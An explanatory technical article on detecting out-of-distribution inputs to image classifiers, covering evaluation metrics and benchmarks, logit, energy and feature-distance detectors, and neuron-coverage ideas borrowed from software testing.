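# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs from Neuron Activation States in Deep Classifiers

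## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model was trained on. For an image classifier, which sorts images into a fixed list of classes, the usual definition is narrower: an image is OOD if it belongs to none of those classes. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as the training set and belongs to one of the classes. The problem comes up wherever a classifier receives images that nobody selected for it. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, the model may receive pictures of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it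 will still output one of its lesion types.

Many detectors for such inputs are post-hoc, meaning they work with a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest use only the classifier's final output. Another family flags an input when it puts neurons inside the network into states that training data rarely produced. A related family, activation shaping, edits the neurons' outputs before computing an ordinary confidence score.

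### From pixels to an answer

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Many image networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, t), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. For example, with weights 1.5 and −1.0 and a bias of 0.1, the inputs 0.9 and 0.2 give 1.35 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.25, so the activation is 1.25. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many labelled examples until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels.

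The network's neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the image's pixels as input, and each later layer takes the outputs of earlier ones. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) note in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that early layers carry a good deal of information about an image's style, while later layers carry more about its content. The penultimate layer is the last layer of features before the final linear classifier, which has no ReLU and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit.

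A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With C classes and logits z₁, …, z_C, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts "cat".

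These probabilities add up to one whatever the image, and one of the listed classes always comes out on top. Nothing in the formula corresponds to "none of the above". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, put much of the blame on this closed design, and their examples include a picture of rocks that a network labelled as a baseball. (When they write "penultimate layer" they mean the logits, one step later than the usual sense of the term.)

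Bendale and Boult report that softmax spreads probability thinly over all the classes for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, or as −8, −9 and −10, which might come from an image with hardly any evidence for any class.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a stronger result for ReLU networks, showing that in almost every direction, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger factor α, αx eventually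 stays inside a single region, where each logit changes by a fixed amount per unit of α. Unless two classes tie exactly, the gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows without limit. For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)), which is 73% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 20.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. Even so, the theorem removes any general reason to treat high confidence as a sign that an input resembles the training data.

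### A score and a threshold

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of a detector as a scoring function S, which assigns each input x a number S(x), and a threshold λ. S measures how foreign an input is, so the detector flags x as OOD when S(x) ≥ λ. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the neuron activation coverage (NAC) detector, uses a score that measures familiarity instead, so the detector accepts x as ID when the score is at least λ. Negating the score converts one convention into the other. From here on, a high score means a familiar input.

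Most research focuses on the score S. The right threshold λ depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Raising λ rejects more OOD inputs but also more ID inputs. If a hospital passes every rejected image to a doctor, these false alarms take up doctors' time.

### New objects, new appearances

Suppose a classifier's classes include dog but not bicycle. A photograph of a bicycle is a semantic shift, because its subject belongs to none of the classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, because the image looks different but the correct label is still dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes. Its example of covariate shift is a system running at night, when the categories may all be familiar but performance is likely to drop.

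In the OpenOOD benchmarks, only semantic shift makes an image OOD. Zhang and colleagues state that a blurry dog is still in-distribution and that the classifier should still label it a dog. Their formal definition, which takes images and labels jointly, makes a distribution OOD relative to a reference distribution if some region contains nearly all of its probability and practically none of the reference distribution's. Pictures of cars meet this definition against a dataset of animals. Read strictly, the definition would also include a set of heavily blurred dogs if the reference data contained no heavy blur, but in practice the label determines whether an image counts as OOD.

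Whether a dataset is OOD therefore depends on the classifier's training data. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, is OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles. For a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, Yang, Zhou and Liu count the same pictures as covariate-shifted ID data, because they show the same ten digits in a different style. In what they call full-spectrum detection, the ID test data includes covariate-shifted images, which a good detector accepts while rejecting images of new classes. Most current detectors do markedly worse on this task.

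The term OOD is sometimes used more loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, illustrate how neurons behave on OOD data by treating photographs as ID and sketches as OOD. Both come from the PACS dataset and show the same kinds of object, so this is a covariate shift as defined above.

Semantic shifts also differ in how far they take an image from the training data. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of other objects, drawn from the same larger collection, Tiny Images. The two sets therefore differ mainly in what the pictures show, which makes CIFAR-100 a near-OOD test set for a CIFAR-10 classifier. SVHN is far-OOD because its images show digits and also have different low-level statistics. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD as semantic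 shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift with an obvious covariate shift.

A detector can therefore do well on a far-OOD set by reacting to appearance alone, even though it should not react that way to the blurred dog. Critics of early OOD benchmarks similarly complained that detectors could get good results by spotting superficial differences between datasets.

### AUROC and FPR95

OOD detection papers mostly report two numbers, both easy to calculate by hand. Here are ten invented detector scores, five for ID images and five for OOD images, in descending order.

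| Score | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The ID images that score 0.91 and 0.84 outscore all five OOD images, which gives 10 correctly ordered pairs. Those at 0.78 and 0.66 outscore four each, which adds 8, and the one at 0.45 outscores three. The total is 21 out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% on average. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting half.

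FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Here, 95% of the five ID images is 4.75, so the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 0.45. It then also accepts the OOD images with scores of 0.80 and 0.52, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID images. If the ID image at 0.45 had scored 0.10 instead, AUROC would fall from 84% to 72%, while FPR95 would jump from 40% to 100%. The effect is smaller on real test sets, since with 9,000 ID images the threshold can reject 450 of them, but a long tail of low-scoring ID images still worsens FPR95 far more than AUROC.

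FPR95 also depends on which class is called positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. In their text, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and the false positives are ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags. For the ten scores above, catching all five OOD images means flagging everything at or below 0.80, including the ID images at 0.78, 0.66 and 0.45. FPR95 is then 60% instead of 40% for the same detector on the same data. AUROC is 84% under either definition, because swapping the class labels does not change which image in a pair has the higher score.

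Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never say which one they use, and warned that the resulting figures are different metrics under one name. Later papers still use both conventions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs mistaken for ID, while *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ID inputs mistaken for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two by declaring OOD the positive class but measuring FPR at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Below, FPR95 has the first meaning explained above, the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUROC is safer for comparing results between papers.

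Treating ID as the positive class also has a practical advantage. The threshold then depends only on ID scores, so an engineer can set it before seeing any OOD images. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold changes with each OOD test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to benchmarks that allow this, because a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs.

Their other complaint is that both AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten numbers in the table would change neither. Neither metric can distinguish a detector whose ID and OOD scores lie far apart from one whose scores are correctly ordered but close together. The first is easier to use because a slightly misplaced threshold causes fewer errors.

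### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Comparing detectors also requires agreement on the data, and for years there was very little. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets used in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. OpenOOD v1.5 sets standard test sets for four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), ImageNet-1K (about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing.

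| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |
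| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |

Places365 contains images of scenes, and Textures contains images of surface patterns. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset related to ImageNet-1K, while NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. OpenImage-O comes from the general photo collection Open Images, and iNaturalist from a collection of wildlife and plant photographs. Datasets like these can overlap in content, so for the CIFAR-10 benchmark the curators had to remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 that showed things belonging to CIFAR-10 classes.

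For the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, three times and report the mean and standard deviation over the runs. For ImageNet-1K, they test post-hoc detectors on ready-made classifiers, chiefly a 50-layer ResNet-50, without repeated runs, so readers cannot tell whether another training run would reverse a half-point gap between two detectors. The main figure for each near or far group is the AUROC averaged over its datasets, so the 5,879 images of NINCO together count as much as the 49,000 of SSB-hard.

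Many detectors have settings to tune, such as a cut-off for large activations. Some earlier papers tuned them on the same OOD images they used for testing, which inflates the results. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate ID and OOD validation data. The ID validation data consists of 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and 5,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's official validation set. The OOD validation images share no classes with the OOD test images. An automatic search picks the setting with the best AUROC on the validation data before the detector is run on the test sets. Tuning and test images can still come from the same source. Tiny ImageNet is used for both tuning and near-OOD testing with CIFAR, and OpenImage-O for both tuning and far-OOD testing with ImageNet.

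"Near" and "far" mean slightly different things in the top and bottom halves of the table. For CIFAR, the curators sorted the test sets by content, with photographs of objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. They found no clear way to do this for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they put the datasets on which existing detectors performed worse in the near group. Detectors' lower performance on near-OOD data is therefore a finding on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it partly follows from how the datasets were grouped. The groups have also changed between versions of OpenOOD. In the first version, the far group for ImageNet consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN, and did not include iNaturalist or OpenImage-O.

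Most of the test sets in the older literature count as far-OOD under OpenOOD v1.5. So do those in Liu and colleagues' main comparison: MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 for the CIFAR classifiers, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O for ImageNet.

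## Detectors based on logits, energy and feature distance

The most obvious familiarity score is the classifier's own top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline, and papers on new detectors still compare against it. Its usual name is maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

S(x) = max(p₁, …, p_C).

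When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. MSP still worked fairly well as a detector there, because a randomly chosen digit image scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The method does not require the top probability to be an accurate measure of confidence, only to be generally lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

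### Maximum logit and energy

A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar images. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) points out that many ImageNet classes look alike, so the softmax may divide the probability for an ordinary photograph among several of them. The paper proposes replacing the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the largest logit, max(z₁, …, z_C), called MaxLogit. A high logit for a second class lowers MSP but doesn't change the largest logit. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, MaxLogit had an average AUROC of 90.22%, compared with 90.08% for MSP. With a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised AUROC by almost ten points.

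The maximum logit ignores every class but one, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts as a loss of useful information. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, uses all the logits. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_C/T)),

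where log is the natural logarithm and T is a constant called the temperature, here set to 1. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the familiarity score is −E(x), the log of the summed exponentials of the logits.

Here are the three scores for three invented inputs to the cat, dog and truck classifier.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
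| A | 9, 7, 4 | 0.88 | 9 | 9.13 |
| B | 4, 2, −1 | 0.88 | 4 | 4.13 |
| C | 8, 8, 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |

For B, the exponentials of the logits are 54.60, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 62.36, and the logarithm of that sum is 4.13. Each of A's logits is 5 higher than B's, so the two inputs have the same softmax probabilities and the same MSP score, but their energy scores differ by 5. Input C might be a photograph of a cat and a dog together. It is the least familiar of the three by MSP, but the other two scores place it close to A.

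Liu, Owens and colleagues report an example in which the same classifier assigned a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number nearly equal top probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but different energy scores (11.19 and 7.11).

The three scores are tied together by one identity:

energy score = maximum logit − log(MSP).

For C, this gives 8 − log(0.50) = 8.69. The second term adds nothing when one class has all the probability. It is largest when the classes share the probability equally, where it equals the log of the number of classes, or 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand. For a given maximum logit, the energy score is therefore higher when the probability is spread across classes. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 have an energy score of 6.10, slightly above the 6.00 for logits of 6, 0 and 0, but the maximum logit ranks them in the opposite order. It is not obvious which order is right, because evidence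 for three classes at once could come from a crowded but familiar photograph or from something that belongs to none of them.

Liu, Owens and colleagues derive the low energy of training images from the usual training loss, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class. The loss pushes the correct logit up and the others down, and since the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials, the energy of training images falls overall. The researchers also interpret energy as a guide to how probable an input is under the training distribution, but the loss alone does not guarantee this. Adding 5 to all three logits of an image changes its energy by 5 but not its loss, so two classifiers with the same loss on every training image can rank those images differently by energy.

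Energy also depends partly on the class. According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes get larger logits on ID data even when the evidence for the particular image is no stronger. *TriScore* averages each class's logit over a set of ID images and subtracts that average before computing the energy. Energy has become the usual final score in activation shaping even without this correction.

All three logit scores fail when an OOD image has the features that the classifier uses to tell its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. If a dog has some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently label it a truck, because training did not require it to learn what separates dogs from vehicles.

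Li and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, in which familiar images have uncertain labels. They compared OOD photographs with ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one correct label. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%, so the clear separation of inputs B and C in the table is a favourable case. Using raw logits removes one reason for low scores on ambiguous images, but in practice the scores still distinguish poorly between ambiguous and unfamiliar images.

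### What the logits leave out

Feature-based detectors use the activations of the penultimate layer, which form the feature vector h. The final layer computes the logits from it as z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten logits, so h can change along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Such a change, however large, also leaves the MSP, maximum logit and energy the same, because they are computed from the logits.

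*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that one can alter an image drastically while changing its features only in directions that W maps to zero. The altered image looks unlike any training image, but the classifier remains as confident as before. A detector that measures distance in the full feature space might detect it.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The centre of the cloud for class c is μ_c, the average feature vector of its training images. Its shape comes from a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. To estimate Σ, they subtract from each training image's features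 the mean of its own class, then pool the deviations from all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c and the familiarity score are

d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),  S(x) = −min_c d_c(x).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where training features vary a lot and more where they hardly vary.

Take a class with its mean at (0, 0) and two features that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

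d = (h₁² − 1.6·h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.36.

| Feature vector | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.6 / 0.36 = 10 |

The second point is half as far from the mean but much less typical, because one feature is above its mean while the other is below. Each value is only one standard deviation from its mean, so a detector that checked the two features separately would score the point at (2, 2) as more unusual.

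All classes share one covariance matrix partly because a single class can have too few images to estimate its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while a covariance matrix for 512 features has more than 131,000 distinct entries. A matrix estimated from one class alone would not have an inverse.

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this choice. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in the log density of every class and cancels when one compares classes. The remaining terms are linear in h, as in a softmax classifier, so they argue that the features of a softmax classifier might well be Gaussian. But a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, since many other distributions also lead to a softmax. Unlike the softmax, the Mahalanobis score keeps hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which grows as h moves away from all the classes at once.

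*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested whether features are Gaussian in several ImageNet classifiers. Gaussian features in a high-dimensional space should all have nearly the same length (the square root of the sum of squared activations) within a class. In SwinV2-B, a large transformer image classifier, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. The spread of individual classes also differed considerably from the shared covariance. In another transformer, trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularisation, the features came close to the Gaussian model, and the Mahalanobis detector was known to work well on it.

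The mismatch can make the detector miss OOD images. In the SwinV2-B, long feature vectors tended to get large Mahalanobis distances and short ones small distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. A plain black image contains little for the network to respond to, so it produces small activations and a short feature vector, and the detector may accept it as ID. To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. The Gaussian model then fits better, and detection improves on most of the classifiers they tried.

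Papers use the name "Mahalanobis" for different detectors. The original version perturbs the image slightly to raise its score, computes a distance at several layers, and combines the distances with weights fitted on validation data. Most later papers use only the penultimate layer and leave out the perturbation. Wang and colleagues found that including lower layers made the detector much worse on one ImageNet classifier, with an average AUROC of 56%.

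### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over all directions in feature space, including those that don't help distinguish classes. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort et al., 2021) found that this makes near-OOD images harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the paper split the distance into contributions from independent directions. OOD images deviated more than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the many remaining directions, the two groups deviated about equally, and the sum of these contributions obscured the difference.

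Their fix is to subtract a background distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. With d₀ as the squared Mahalanobis distance to this background, the score is

S(x) = −min_c (d_c(x) − d₀(x)).

Up to constants, this compares how probable the features are under the best-fitting class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole.

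Suppose two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and within each class the two features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Only the first feature separates the classes. The background distribution has mean (0, 0), with variance 1 + 9 = 10 in the first feature and 1 in the second.

| Feature vector | Distance to nearest class, d_c | Background distance, d₀ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
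| (3, 3) | 9 | 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The first input is at the centre of a class in the feature that distinguishes the classes and is unusual only in the shared feature, which might be brightness. The second is halfway between the classes. The plain Mahalanobis distance cannot separate the two inputs, but the relative version gives the second a clearly higher out-of-distribution score.

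The subtraction is a correction for near-OOD inputs, but it also discards evidence that could identify far-OOD ones. If the first point moves to (3, 30), thirty standard deviations out along the shared feature, its distances become 900 and 900.9. The difference is still −0.9, so the detector would accept it. The example is simplified, since the two covariance estimates never match this exactly in a real network.

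In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the relative version raised AUROC from about 75% to 81%. It helped much less with large pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on the ID data, and the plain distance was slightly better for one of them. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed many of the uninformative features.

### Nearest neighbours in feature space

Class means are a poor description of a class whose images form several separate clusters. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any shape. They had applied a standard statistical test of normality to the features of each class, and every class failed it. Their detector, usually called KNN for k-nearest neighbours, compares a new input directly with the training images:

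1. Divide every training feature vector by its length, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute its ordinary distance to each stored vector, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the negative of the k-th distance as the familiarity score.

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" scores an input by the negative distance from its features to the kth nearest training features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. A larger k keeps one odd training image from making an input look familiar. For example, if the three smallest distances are 0.05, 0.62 and 0.64, the score is −0.05 with k = 1 and −0.64 with k = 3. The main drawback is that the detector has to store features for the whole training set, although search software can find the neighbours in milliseconds.

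Sun and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distance does not perform well on the raw features of a standard classifier, so dividing each feature vector by its length is essential. After the division, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), which leaves only the vector's direction. The detector therefore cannot distinguish an input from one that activates the same features half as strongly, a difference that would normally show up in the energy score.

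Detectors that drop the Gaussian assumption still need a useful distance. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others, an effect known as hubness. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, blame hubness for cases where OOD images are deceptively close to the training data. On one ImageNet transformer, they measured an AUROC of 45% for KNN, which is worse than guessing.

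Both KNN and the Mahalanobis detector also assume that distance in feature space reflects difference in meaning, but a classifier only learns the distinctions its labels require. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and treated dogs as OOD. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 54%, barely above chance. A better distance formula can do little here, because the features hold little information about how dogs differ from cats.

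### ViM

Wang and colleagues' detector, virtual-logit matching or ViM, combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features leave the region that training data normally occupies. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The space spanned by these directions is the main (or principal) subspace, and the part of a feature vector at right angles to it is the residual. ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class that stands for "unknown":

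1. Shift the origin of feature space so that the bias terms drop out of the logits.
2. Find the D directions along which the training features extend furthest. Wang and colleagues use D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for smaller ones.
3. For a new input, compute the residual r, the part of its shifted feature vector that these directions cannot account for.
4. Multiply the length of r by a constant α to get the virtual logit, z₀ = α‖r‖.
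5. Add z₀ to the ordinary logits and apply softmax. The higher the probability of the extra class, the less familiar the input.

The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. It equals the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length. Without it, a short residual would vanish next to logits of 10 or 20 once softmax took the exponentials. The final ranking is the same as for the score

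S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) − α‖r‖,

which is the energy score minus a penalty for leaving the main subspace.

Suppose the training images have an average maximum logit of 9 and an average residual length of 1, so that α = 9. Two inputs both have the logits of input A above, 9, 7 and 4, and so the same energy score of 9.13. If the first has a residual of length 0.6, its virtual logit is 5.4 and the "unknown" class gets a probability of about 2%. If the second has a residual of length 1.5, its virtual logit is 13.5 and the probability is about 99%. No score based on logits alone could separate these inputs. But the probability is only useful for ranking. With the same logits, an input with a residual of average length has a virtual logit of 9 and an "unknown" probability of nearly 50%, so the threshold still has to be set using ID data.

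ViM needs training features to find the subspace and α, but no labels. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) contrasts this with the Mahalanobis detector, which needs labels to compute class means, and with energy, which needs no training data.

The residual detects inputs that combine features in ways training images do not, but it contains no information about classes. An image halfway between two classes can lie entirely within the main subspace, in which case ViM can detect it only through the energy score. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife and plant photographs. Its images had the shortest average residual of their four OOD sets, 4.65 against 8.16 for Textures, and ViM had no advantage over other detectors on them.

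Yang, Kim and Bahk's CORE detector removes the part of the feature vector that points along the predicted class's weights. It measures how well the direction of the remainder matches the average remainder for that class in the training data, then puts this score and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. They suggest that the remainder's direction is more informative than its length. An OOD image may match a class closely enough to get a high logit but still have a remainder that points in an unusual direction.

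Li and colleagues are sceptical of combined scores in general. In their tests, neither ViM nor a simple sum of MSP and Mahalanobis scores consistently beat simpler methods. Combining scores helps when the feature-based and logit-based scores fail on different images. But an OOD image with the same features as an ID image also has the same logits, so both scores fail.

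## Recording which activation patterns and ranges training data produces

The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM detectors all measure how far a feature vector lies from the training data. Another approach is to list the states that neurons took on training images and give a warning when a new input produces a state not on the list. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers have long recorded which parts of a program their tests run.

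### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has run. Statement coverage counts individual instructions, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each if-statement. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, though high coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a European standard for space software that requires 100% statement coverage at two critical levels.

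Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons),

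where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If one image activates neurons 1 and 2 of a six-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 5, the two images together cover three of the six neurons, or 50%.

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a classifier of faces and cars that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Few test images show a red nose, so testers may never find out that the network labels a clown as a car. But this fault involves both neurons together, and neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without revealing the fault.

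*DeepGauge* made the measure finer by recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. Ma and colleagues divide this range into k equal sections and count how many the test inputs reach. If a neuron's training activations run from 0 to 4 and k is 4, test activations of 0.3, 0.8 and 2.5 fall in the first and third sections and cover 50% of the range. An activation of 4.6 lies outside the range, in what Ma and colleagues call the corner-case region. They would have preferred to record each neuron's full distribution but thought this would take too much computation for large networks. The later NAC detector estimates how densely training data fills each part of the range.

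A tester tries to reach new states because they may expose faults that earlier tests missed. A detector checks the same record while the classifier runs and treats a new state as a reason to distrust the classifier's answer.

### Three premises

The argument for such a detector has three premises:

1. Training data puts the network's neurons into a limited set of states.
2. Unfamiliar inputs put them into states outside that set.
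3. The classifier is more likely to make mistakes in those states.

The first premise is almost trivially true for whole activation patterns. Forty ReLU neurons have 2⁴⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. Theoretical work also shows that ReLU networks use far fewer patterns than they could. The detector also needs new ID images to produce mostly patterns already in the record, or it would reject nearly everything, and this requirement is harder to meet. The second premise is probably weakest for near-OOD images.

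Most of the dispute has been about the third premise, because testers wanted to know whether higher coverage helps them find faults. Ma and colleagues thought it did. Coverage rose by most of their measures when they added adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link more directly. They added higher neuron coverage as a second goal to two adversarial attacks, then generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Across 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, coverage correlated strongly and positively with the attack's success in only two, and negatively in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Part of the result may come from the design, since adding a second goal to an attack leaves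 less freedom to pursue the first. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its highest setting, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion about robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images occupy it very sparsely. Earlier studies may therefore have found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, with high coverage contributing little.

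One reply is that the older measures were too crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement, neural coverage (NLC), which uses the variances and covariances of a layer's activations instead of thresholds. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the experiments behind NLC, in which only NLC gave higher coverage to 10,000 ordinary test images than to 1,000 adversarially perturbed images whose predictions had not changed. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other measures respond to dissimilarity and not to faults. Although this is a serious defect in a measure of test quality, an OOD detector needs to be sensitive to dissimilarity.

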